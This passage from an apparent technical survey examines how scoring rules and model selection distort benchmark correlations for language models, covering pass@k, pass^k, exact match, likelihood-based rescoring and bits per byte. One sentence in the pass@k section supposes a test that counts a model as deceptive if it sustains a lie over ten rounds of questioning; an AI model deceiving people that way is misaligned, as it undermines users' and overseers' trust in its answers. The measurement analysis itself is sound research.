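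Olivier and Bell prefer the odds ratio, which is the odds of passing one test among models that pass the other, divided by the same odds among models that fail the other. Pass rates do not limit this ratio, which is about 15 in the example. But estimates of it are very unstable when there are few models. Among 100 models, the expected number that pass the hard test but fail the easy one is about a third. Most samples will contain none, which makes the estimated odds ratio infinite.

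The limit on phi also applies to items within one benchmark. An easy item and a hard item correlate weakly even if both depend on the same ability, so the benchmark can appear to measure more separate abilities than it does. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) estimates how many independent dimensions each of 22 benchmarks measures. For SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI agents to fix real software bugs, the estimate is 7.9 using ordinary correlations between pass/fail results, but about 4 after a correction that estimates the correlations between the underlying quantities.

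Changes in pass rates can also look like changes in what a benchmark measures. As the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 25 to 66 percent, the estimated number of dimensions fell. When Sha and Zhao analyzed only the 70 tasks whose variance had stayed roughly the same, the decline disappeared.

### Narrow groups and extreme groups

Choosing different models can change a correlation as much as choosing different items. If the relation between two abilities is a straight line with even scatter, and r is the correlation across all models, then the correlation in a group selected on the first ability is

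r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where u is the spread of the first ability in the group, divided by its spread across all models. With r = 0.60 and u = 0.5, this gives the 0.35 from the first section. When u is above 1, the correlation rises.

The spread also affects reliability. Preacher and colleagues calculated the reliability of a 15-item pass/fail test of medium difficulty for different parts of a normally distributed group. The table combines their figures with the formula above, for two abilities that correlate at 0.60 across all models. The last column assumes that the 15-item test measures the first ability and a perfect test measures the second.

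| Models compared | Correlation between abilities | Reliability of the test | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Middle half | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Top quarter | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Top and bottom quarters together | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

So three researchers could use the same test on models from the same population and report correlations of 0.18, 0.54 and 0.67. The high reliability in the last row is also an artefact, because the test easily separates the two outer quarters but ranks models poorly within each, where its reliability is 0.35.

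Comparisons of leading models resemble the third row. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected scores for 34 models on SWE-bench Verified and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.72. But the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench, while their GPQA scores spanned 9.1 points. At a success rate of about 80 percent, sampling 500 tasks gives a SWE-bench score a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is larger than the 1.3-point spread. A correlation between the two benchmarks among those five models would therefore mean very little.

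The same effect appears in research on audio quality. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) divided speech recordings into groups by how highly listeners had rated them. Within these narrow groups, the correlations between software's quality scores and listeners' ratings differed considerably from those for the full set and were often lower.

Psychologists have long made the opposite error of studying only extreme groups. Preacher and colleagues trace it to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 picked the 5 most intelligent and 6 least intelligent children from a class of 32 and compared their results on mental tests. This method gives more statistical power to detect a relation with the same number of test-takers. But it exaggerates the strength of the relation and hides any curve or threshold in the middle of the range. A study that compares a few very small models with a few of the best ones has both problems.

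Even a list of recent models can cover a wide range. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 frontier configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and release date accounted for half of the variance in the main dimension behind the scores. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. Zhu also cites a study by Kearns of an older leaderboard, where removing the differences that model scale predicts lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The higher figure is useful for predicting how a much larger model will score, while the lower one is closer to what someone needs to judge whether two abilities go together in otherwise similar models. Zhu warns that adjusting for release date removes real progress along with the shared trend.

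The formula for selected groups also works in reverse, so a researcher who knows the spread in both groups can correct a correlation that is too low or too high. Preacher and colleagues suggest reporting the slope of the regression line instead. If the relation is linear, selecting models on the first ability changes the correlation but not the slope.

Under these assumptions, narrowing the range can shrink a correlation towards zero but cannot reverse its sign. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about stories) correlated at about 0.50 across 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models. Adjusting for model size hardly changed the negative correlation. Narrowing the range cannot fully explain this reversal, and Sha and Zhao suggest that selection or differences in training may be responsible. Selection could produce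 the reversal if models tend to become well known for being good at one of the two skills. Models that are weak at both would then be missing from the subset, and among the rest, a low score on one test would tend to go with a high score on the other.

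## Theory and ranking tests: pass@k, pass^k and exact match

An evaluator can move a benchmark off its floor, or up against its ceiling, without changing a single item. It is enough to give each model several attempts and change the rule for what counts as a pass. Suppose a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. Three common rules turn a success rate into a score:

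- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k.
- Exact match gives credit only if every part of an answer is right. For an answer of L tokens (the word fragments that language models write one after another), it is about p^L, where p is now the chance of getting one token right.

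### What the rules do to a success rate

| Success rate p | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Pass@10 turns per-attempt success rates of 0.3 and 0.6 into 0.97 and 0.9999. On a benchmark of 30 equally hard problems, the two models would differ by less than one problem on pass@10, but by nine on average accuracy. On very hard tasks, though, pass@k can lift models off the floor. Pass@100 turns success rates of 0.001 and 0.01 into 0.10 and 0.63, while with one attempt per problem both models would probably score zero. Pass^k separates models that are nearly perfect and puts the rest near zero.

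The slope of pass@k against the success rate p is k(1 − p)^(k − 1). A scoring rule stretches differences between models where its slope is above 1 and shrinks them where it is below 1. Pass@10 stretches differences only when p is below about 0.23, and pass@100 only when p is below about 0.05. Pass^10 stretches them only when p is above about 0.77.

An evaluator who records only whether any of ten attempts succeeded, instead of all ten results, loses information (as defined in the previous section) about p. The single result keeps 96 percent of that information at p = 0.01, 60 percent at p = 0.1, 12 percent at p = 0.3 and 0.2 percent at p = 0.6.

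These rules can weaken correlations even without any noise. If five models have success rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on every item, their pass@10 scores correlate with their success rates at 0.75, and so do their pass^10 scores. The two sets of scores correlate with each other at only 0.30, although both rules put the models in the same order. A planning test might count the best of ten attempts, while a deception test counts a model as deceptive only if it keeps up a lie through ten rounds of questions. Even if each of the five models had the same success rate per attempt as per round, scores on the two tests would correlate at only 0.30.

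### Estimating the scores from a limited number of attempts

In practice an evaluator doesn't know p, and has only n attempts at an item, of which c succeeded. The usual estimate of pass@k, which Yang (2026) sets out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 3 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@k is 0.92. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 0.83. This shortcut is too low on average because the curve bends downwards, while the estimate from groups is unbiased. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k).

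An estimate can be right on average and still be very noisy. If k equals the number of attempts, n, there is only one group of k attempts, so the estimate is 1 after any success and 0 otherwise. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't Pass@k* that rankings by pass@k become unstable as k approaches n. The noise is worse on a benchmark with few problems, because there are fewer estimates to average.

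Another variant, G-Pass@k, is the chance that at least a chosen share of k attempts succeeds. With a share of one half and k = 8, a model needs at least four successes. Success rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 then become about 0.005, 0.19, 0.64 and 1.00, so differences between models shrink near both ends of the scale and grow in the middle. Setting the share to 1 gives pass^k.

### Exact match

A language model writes its tokens in order, so the chance of a fully correct answer is the chance of a correct first token, times the chance of a correct second token after a correct first one, and so on through all L tokens. If each of these chances equals p, the probability of an exact match is p^L. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises exact match from 0.001 to 0.35, and raising p from 0.9 to 1 raises it to 1. Some experiments on whether abilities that appear suddenly are artifacts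 of the metric rely on this curve.

Using one average accuracy for p assumes that the tokens are equally hard and that errors on them are independent. Real answers can break both assumptions. For example, a model that makes an early mistake in a sum may well get the later digits wrong too. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of tokens right on a set of ten-token answers. If its errors were independent, it would match about 35 percent of the answers exactly. If its errors all fell in the same tenth of the answers, it would match 90 percent. If every answer had one token that the model always got wrong and nine that it always got right, it would match none.

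### Breadth and consistency

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over items, so it depends on how a model's success rates vary between items as well as on their mean. For example, a steady model might solve every item with probability 0.5, while a split model always solves half of the items and never solves the others. Both have an average accuracy of 0.5. At k = 10, the steady model's pass@k is 0.999 and the split model's is 0.5. The ranking reverses under pass^k, where the steady model scores 0.001 and the split model still scores 0.5.

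This example supports a common defense of pass@k, that it measures breadth, meaning how many problems a model can solve at all. A programmer with good automatic tests can run ten attempts and keep one that works, so they should prefer the steady model. A shop that lets an agent handle refunds without supervision needs the same request to succeed every time, so pass^k is more useful there.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) replaces the single number with a curve called Cover@τ, the share of items that a model solves with probability at least τ. For the steady model, this share is 1 up to τ = 0.5 and 0 above it. For the split model, it is one half at every τ above zero. The paper proves that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve. Pass@1 weights all values of τ equally, but pass@10 puts about 89 percent of its weight on values below 0.2. Two models with the same pass@10 may therefore differ greatly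 in how many items they solve reliably.

The difference between breadth and consistency can be large in tests of AI agents. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) reports results for 37 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, each with three attempts at each of 68 office-style tasks. On average, the agents passed 66 percent of the tasks at least once, but only 29 percent all three times. Their average success rate per attempt was 47 percent. If every agent had that success rate on every task, they would pass about 85 percent of the tasks at least once and 11 percent all three times.

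The agents were therefore less steady across tasks than one would expect from the average. From Xiao's three averages, one can calculate that an agent failed all three attempts at a task in about 34 percent of cases, passed one in 20 percent, two in 18 percent and all three in 29 percent. All three attempts had the same result in almost two thirds of cases.

To combine several scores, ClawProBench's public leaderboard converts the any-of-three and all-of-three results back into success rates per attempt by reversing the formulas for pass@3 and pass^3. This recovers the actual success rate only if every task is equally hard for the model. For the averages above, reversing pass@3 gives 0.30 and reversing pass^3 gives 0.66, but the actual rate was 0.47.

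### Tests of ranking stability

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues propose a Bayesian score as an alternative to pass@k. For pass/fail results, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a model's record on each problem, then averages the resulting success rates. The method also gives a range of uncertainty and can handle partial credit. Because the adjustment is the same for every model, the score ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so any test of its rankings against those of pass@k also tests average accuracy against pass@k.

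Hariri and colleagues ran that comparison on four mathematics competitions of 30 problems each, with 80 attempts per problem. They measured how many attempts it took for the ranking of eleven models to settle into the order given by average accuracy over all 80. On HMMT 2025, the ranking settled after an average of 44 attempts with the Bayesian score and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, the averages were 27 and 49.

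The choice of reference favours the Bayesian score, because a pass@k ranking can be perfectly stable and still differ from the ranking by average accuracy. But noise explains at least part of the gap. In a simulation that replaced the models with sets of biased coins, every method eventually reached the true order, but pass@k and its variants took longer. Close comparisons needed many attempts. When two sets of coins had average success rates of 0.608 and 0.621, the better set came out ahead only 84 percent of the time after 80 attempts at each of 30 problems. Reaching 95 percent took about 200 attempts per problem.

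Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, compared 72 ranking methods on 20 models and the same four competitions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 when they disagree on every pair. With all 80 attempts, the average agreement with the ranking by accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.95, and 19 to 34 methods gave exactly the same order, depending on the competition. On HMMT 2025, the hardest of the four, pass@2 had a τ of 0.937, so it ordered about 6 of the 190 pairs of models differently from accuracy. Much of this disagreement may reflect what pass@2 measures, and more attempts would not remove that part. The paper notes that ranking methods can disagree even with unlimited data because they can measure different quantities.

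With a single attempt per problem, the best methods reached between 0.78 and 0.86 on the individual competitions, which means they put roughly 7 to 11 percent of model pairs in the wrong order. The researchers left pass@k out of this comparison because it needs at least two attempts to differ from average accuracy. Their results therefore show that pass@2 is a reasonable way to rank models when attempts are plentiful, but they don't show how well it works when attempts are scarce.

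Both studies keep the 30 problems of each competition fixed, so they leave out the error that comes from which problems the organizers happened to choose. More attempts cannot reduce that error. Yang calculated how the number of problems affects a comparison of two versions of a model, given about a million attempts in total. With 4,000 problems, a test would have an 88 percent chance of detecting that one version falls behind at some value of k, compared with only 49 percent for 1,000 problems and four times as many attempts at each.

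### The dispute about reinforcement learning

Researchers have also used pass@k to study what a model learns from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and is trained to make successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models, the same models before this training, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find solutions more reliably but adds none that the base model could not already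 produce.

The ceiling at large k weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. At k = 256, a model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts gets 99 percent credit for it, almost the same as a model that solves it every time. Nearly all the remaining differences come from problems with success rates below about 0.02. If the two models' curves only converge as k grows, that is little evidence about training, because the curves of any two models that can solve the same problems will converge.

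A real crossing, by contrast, means that training lowered the model's success rate on some problems. If the rate had risen or stayed the same on every problem, pass@k would be at least as high as before at every k. But a crossing is a poor guide to the overall change. Suppose training raises the success rate on 97 problems from 0.3 to 0.8 and lowers it on three others from 0.02 to zero. Average accuracy rises from 0.29 to 0.78, while pass@256 falls from almost 1.00 to 0.97.

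At still larger k, guessing becomes a problem. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would score 0.12 at k = 128 and 0.64 at k = 1,024. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues also note that even random text would eventually contain a solution if k were astronomically large. The argument therefore needs a k large enough to reveal rare abilities but small enough that a correct answer is still evidence of ability.

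*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a proof that, once k is large enough, the base model overtakes on pass@k every trained model that has a higher pass@1. The proof assumes that training which specializes a model must lower its success rate on some problem, and that this loss falls on the problem the model was least likely to solve. At such large k, all the other problems have reached the ceiling, so the hardest problem alone determines which model scores higher, even if training produced large gains on the others.

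Yang tested whether the reported crossings were larger than chance would produce. Of nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one passed a test that required both an early lead and a later deficit. It passed narrowly, and no longer passed after a correction for the number of tests. The other crossings may still be real, since some comparisons had little chance of detecting a small one.

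Limits on answer length also affected the results. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31 percent of its attempts and its trained version in 12 percent. The evaluation counted unfinished answers as wrong, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens on the same problems, the base model finished far more of its answers, and the curves did cross, with a crossing that passed the test.

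Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters led their base model by 8 and 11 points at k = 1, fell behind it somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, and were 2 points behind at k = 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. In a separate experiment, the models from four reinforcement learning runs all fell behind near k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. Crossings therefore occur, but not with every model at the values of k that researchers usually test.

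The losses came from 2 or 3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve. On these, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, even though training improved the models' average success on hard problems. Training can affect problems that look equally hard in very different ways. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model succeeded in 105 attempts on one and in none on the other.

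*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training enabled a model to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, however, the model lost the ability to solve more and more problems that it could solve before. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the base model sets an upper limit, although a model that failed 256 times may still have had a small chance of success.

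*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite of Yue's pattern in one category of tasks for tool-using agents. The base model was slightly ahead at k = 1, with 0.36 against 0.34, but the trained model overtook it near k = 4 and led by 4 points at k = 64. The base model scored 0.77 at k = 64, far enough below the ceiling that a good number of the tasks still affected the comparison.

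## Rescoring experiments: the same language-model answers under different metrics

An evaluator can score a language model on a multiple-choice test without having it write anything. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the evaluator can append each offered answer to the question and calculate the probability that the model would write it. These probabilities can be turned into either a smooth score or a pass/fail score. If the two scores correlate differently with another variable, the difference must come from the scoring, because the model and the questions are the same.

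### Five scores from the same probabilities

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, compared five scores in this way. For a single question they are:

- The log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. It is never positive, and values closer to zero are better.
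- The probability of the right answer over the vocabulary, which is the same quantity without the logarithm. The vocabulary contains every token the model can write, so the right answer competes with all other possible text.
- The probability of the right answer among the choices. This divides the previous score by the sum of the probabilities of all the offered answers.
- The Brier score. For each offered answer, the evaluator takes the difference between its probability among the choices and the ideal value (1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares it, and adds up the squares. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.
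- Accuracy, which is 1 if the right answer is the most probable of the choices and 0 otherwise.

The table applies them to an invented four-option question and three models, ordered by training compute (the amount of calculation used to train each one).

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | −4.6 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Its probability over the vocabulary | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
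| Probabilities of the three wrong answers | 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.030, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.020, 0.010, 0.010 |
| Probability of the right answer among the choices | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the right answer doubles from each model to the next, so the first two scores improve steadily with compute. But the medium model gives even more probability to one of the wrong answers, so its other three scores are worse than the small model's, although only the last of them is pass/fail.

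### How much each step loses

Schaeffer and colleagues ran five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Each family contains models of different sizes, or versions of one model saved at different points in training. For every question, the researchers calculated how strongly each score correlated with training compute across the models in a family.

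On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90 percent of the questions in every model family had a rank correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood. Removing the logarithm made no difference, because it leaves the models in the same order. Restricting the probabilities to the offered choices reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40 percent. Switching to the Brier score left that share almost unchanged, and switching to accuracy lowered it further.

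The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether the five scores came out in the same order for each combination of benchmark, family and summary statistic, and the order was the same in at least 82 percent of cases.

Much of the loss therefore comes before the pass/fail cut. The formulas given earlier for cutting a score in two describe only that last step. The Brier score avoids the cut but cannot recover the information already lost by restricting to the answer choices. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used it in 2023 to smooth out apparent jumps in ability, but a score can vary smoothly and still follow compute poorly.

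Some of the final drop, from the Brier score to accuracy, is arithmetic. If the four largest of eight models pass a question and the four smallest fail it, the rank correlation with compute is 0.87, the highest a pass/fail result can reach with eight models. If only the largest model passes, the correlation is 0.58, so the question falls below the 0.75 threshold even if the models improve perfectly regularly.

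The earlier and larger drop is caused by how the model distributes probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. It passes if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong answers, since each gets only 0.2, but it fails if one wrong answer gets all 0.6. In the data, even among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probabilities of the wrong answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

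Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a shift of probability from one wrong answer to another matters only if one of them can overtake the right answer. They don't measure how much of the loss remains in a benchmark's average. Their correlations are for single questions and use only about 6 to 13 models each, so they probably make a benchmark's total score seem to follow compute less closely than it does.

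### Fluency and choice

The log-likelihood is not necessarily the better measurement, because it combines two quantities. The probability of the right answer over the vocabulary is the total probability of all the offered answers multiplied by the right answer's share of that total. For the large model in the table, this is 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.04.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, call the negative logarithms of these two numbers the format term and the decision term. The format term depends on whether the model would write any of the offered answers. A model can improve this term by learning what answers to such questions usually look like, without learning which one is right. Accuracy depends only on the decision term. The close relation between log-likelihood and compute may therefore partly reflect better prediction of wording.

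Schaeffer and Koyejo showed how far the two can diverge by calculating the scores of untrained models that give every token the same probability. The models differed only in vocabulary size, which ranged from 256 tokens to about a million. They were scored in bits per byte, the negative base-2 log-likelihood of the right answer divided by the answer's length in bytes (one byte is one letter in plain English text). Lower is better. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the models' scores on the letter of the right option ranged from 4.3 to 10.0 bits per byte. All of them were 23 percent accurate, because they always chose the first option.

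Schaeffer and Koyejo then examined 49 trained models that differed mainly in their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. They made sixteen comparisons, using two sets of models, four benchmarks and two ways of presenting the answers. In every one, the format term accounted for more than half of the differences in bits per byte. The format term may matter less within a family such as Pythia, whose models share a tokenizer.

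### Signal, noise and bits per byte

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) judged scores by a more practical standard, decision accuracy. Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets, then train a large model on whichever dataset did best. This works only if the small models rank the datasets in the same order as large models would. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order, so guessing would give 50 percent.

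They measured each benchmark's signal and noise. Signal is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over the last few saved versions from its training, also divided by the average. Neither predicted decision accuracy well alone, but the ratio of signal to noise correlated with it at 0.79 across benchmarks.

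Heineman and colleagues then replaced the usual score (accuracy, exact match or pass@1) with bits per byte for the correct answer on 30 benchmarks. The table shows some of the largest gains and some cases where the change helped little or did harm. The signal-to-noise ratios are for one-billion-parameter models, and the decisions use 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking at one billion.

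| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct decisions, usual score | Correct decisions, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 1.5 | 64.8 | 48% | 62% |
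| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 69% | 66% |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 4.6 | 3.6 | 50% | 75% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 11.5 | 9.9 | 57% | 59% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 3.6 | 2.5 | 65% | 55% |

The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where small models fail almost every problem. If 25 models were equally good and their scores varied only by normally distributed noise, the expected signal-to-noise ratio would be about 3.9, so the ratio of 1.2 on GSM8K is no evidence that the 25 models compared here differ. Small models also ranked pairs of datasets no better than chance.

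Larger models rise above this floor even when the metric stays the same. On a 500-problem version of Minerva MATH, the signal-to-noise ratio of the usual metric rose from 0.9 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion. On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, the ratio fell from 8.7 at 1.5 billion to about 2 at 32 billion. Heineman and colleagues interpret such declines as a sign of saturation.

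For a single benchmark, the ratio can be a poor guide to decision accuracy. On BoolQ, the ratio rose more than fortyfold, but decisions based on small models were still right only 62 percent of the time. On WinoGrande, the ratio fell slightly, while the share of correct decisions rose from 50 to 75 percent.

In another test, Heineman and colleagues fitted curves to smaller models and used them to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model. Scoring in bits per byte reduced the relative prediction error on 73 percent of the benchmarks but increased it on the rest, sometimes by a lot. On SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6 to 27.8 percent, and on Jeopardy quiz questions from 3.5 to 18.6 percent.

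These tests are limited because the formula for decision accuracy uses the same score for the small models and the large ones. The 77 percent for GSM8K therefore means that the small models' bits per byte predict the large models' bits per byte. It does not show that they predict which large model will solve more problems. On tasks like GSM8K, exact match grades a solution that the model writes, while bits per byte measures the probability the model gives to a solution that somebody else wrote.

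Heineman and colleagues also ranked the subjects of MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and kept only the 16 with the highest ratios, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the full benchmark. Ten of the 20 subjects known to have many wrong answer keys were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected there by chance, so this is only weak evidence that a low ratio indicates faulty questions.

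### Replications from 2026

Several later training experiments also found that bits per byte behaves more regularly than accuracy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models of three sizes with different batch sizes, the amount of data a model processes before each update. On plots for HellaSwag and for an average of eight benchmarks, accuracy varied erratically as batch size changed. Bits per byte fell and then rose smoothly in five of the six plots, and it was lowest near the batch size that gave the lowest loss on ordinary held-out text.

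*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used bits per byte on GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval because its models' accuracy was close to the floor. The results from all training methods and model sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against bits per byte on ordinary text. But both experiments compare one likelihood-based score with another, so some of this agreement is expected.

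Some results remain irregular even under a smooth score. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes behaviours that swung back and forth during training. The swings remained when the researchers used the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, while performance on ten common datasets was stable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that well-chosen metrics make benchmark scaling in general less irregular but don't remove the irregularity.

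### Reference answers and correct answers

Bits per byte is a useful substitute for a pass/fail score only if models that assign the reference answer a higher probability are also better at producing correct answers. The evidence for this is strong when the models cover a wide range and much weaker when they don't.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve that predicts pass@k from the average probability of the reference solutions, using 128 GSM8K problems and Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The curve hardly changed when they fitted it only to models with about a hundred-thousandth of the largest model's compute. A curve based on compute became stable only once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute. However, the two methods predicted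 the largest model's results about equally accurately.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. A weighted likelihood of reference solutions had an average rank correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, about the same as the likelihood of ordinary web text unrelated to the benchmarks (0.36). The paper also combined 80 statistics of each model's next-token probabilities on the reference solutions, using weights learned from other benchmarks, and this raised the correlation to 0.81. The probabilities therefore contain a good deal of information about ability, but a likelihood score captures little of it when the models are this varied.

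The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score can be weak even when the models were trained on the same documents in the same order. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured it across 85 versions of one network that differed in their tokenizers, using bits per byte on each benchmark's reference answers. Lower bits per byte are better, so a strong relation would give a correlation close to −1. The correlations were −0.30 on GSM8K, −0.28 on HumanEval, −0.22 on MBPP and +0.02 on BLiMP, a test of grammar.

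Attenuation explains some of this. The networks were similar in ability, and their benchmark scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between repeated training runs. If both figures are standard deviations, the scores' reliabilities are between about 0.31 and 0.83. Even at the lowest reliability, Spearman's formula would only strengthen the GSM8K correlation from −0.30 to −0.54. Attenuation also cannot explain the result on BLiMP, which had the least noisy score and the weakest correlation.

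The relation between metrics also depends on the benchmark. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) examined models after compression, which makes a model smaller with some loss of quality. The correlation between accuracy and perplexity ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model and is calculated from the average log-likelihood per token. Compression can make all the answer options less probable without changing their order, which worsens perplexity but leaves accuracy the same.

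In an extreme example from *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), two models each give a probability of 0.4 to every correct token of a short sentence with seven tokens and 20 bytes, so both score 0.46 bits per byte. One model always ranks the correct token first because it spreads the remaining probability thinly, while the other never does because it always gives a wrong token more than 0.4. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) also shows mathematically that selecting by perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models. If a model becomes more confident, selecting by perplexity favours it only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

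In mathematics and programming, the probability a model gives to the reference solution can also be misleading, because a problem usually has many correct solutions. The probability is low if the model would use a different valid method, and high if it has memorized the reference, even if it couldn't solve a similar problem.

### Other abilities and closed models

Neither Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) nor Heineman and colleagues tested whether smoother scores strengthen the correlation between two different abilities, and a strong correlation with compute does not answer that question. A shared upward trend makes any two scores correlate, as with release date in Zhu's data, and a smoother score can follow that trend more closely. Replacing a pass/fail score with a likelihood can therefore turn a correlation that is too low into one that is too high. A more informative test would correlate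 the same pairs of benchmarks under both kinds of score, using models trained with similar amounts of compute.

Scoring a model by likelihood requires its next-token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Patel and colleagues note that closed models can still supply reference solutions, since this requires only text. Likelihood scoring is also a problem for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability of the right answer immediately after the question leaves out that reasoning. For an agent that has to repair a program or book a flight, there may be no reference text to score, in which case a graded score has to come from what the agent did.

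## Rescoring experiments: agent runs with graded credit

Many tests of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task) measure a number and then convert it to a pass or fail. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the agent's query and passes it if the time is below a threshold, but the benchmark records only whether it passed, not the time.

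Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored released runs from several agent benchmarks to measure how much information is lost to pass/fail scoring. They say that a single pass or fail per task is often too coarse to separate agents that perform similarly, and that it gives no credit for beating the reference solution. A run that beats the reference by a factor of ten therefore scores the same as one that just matches it.

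### Ties at the top of the leaderboard

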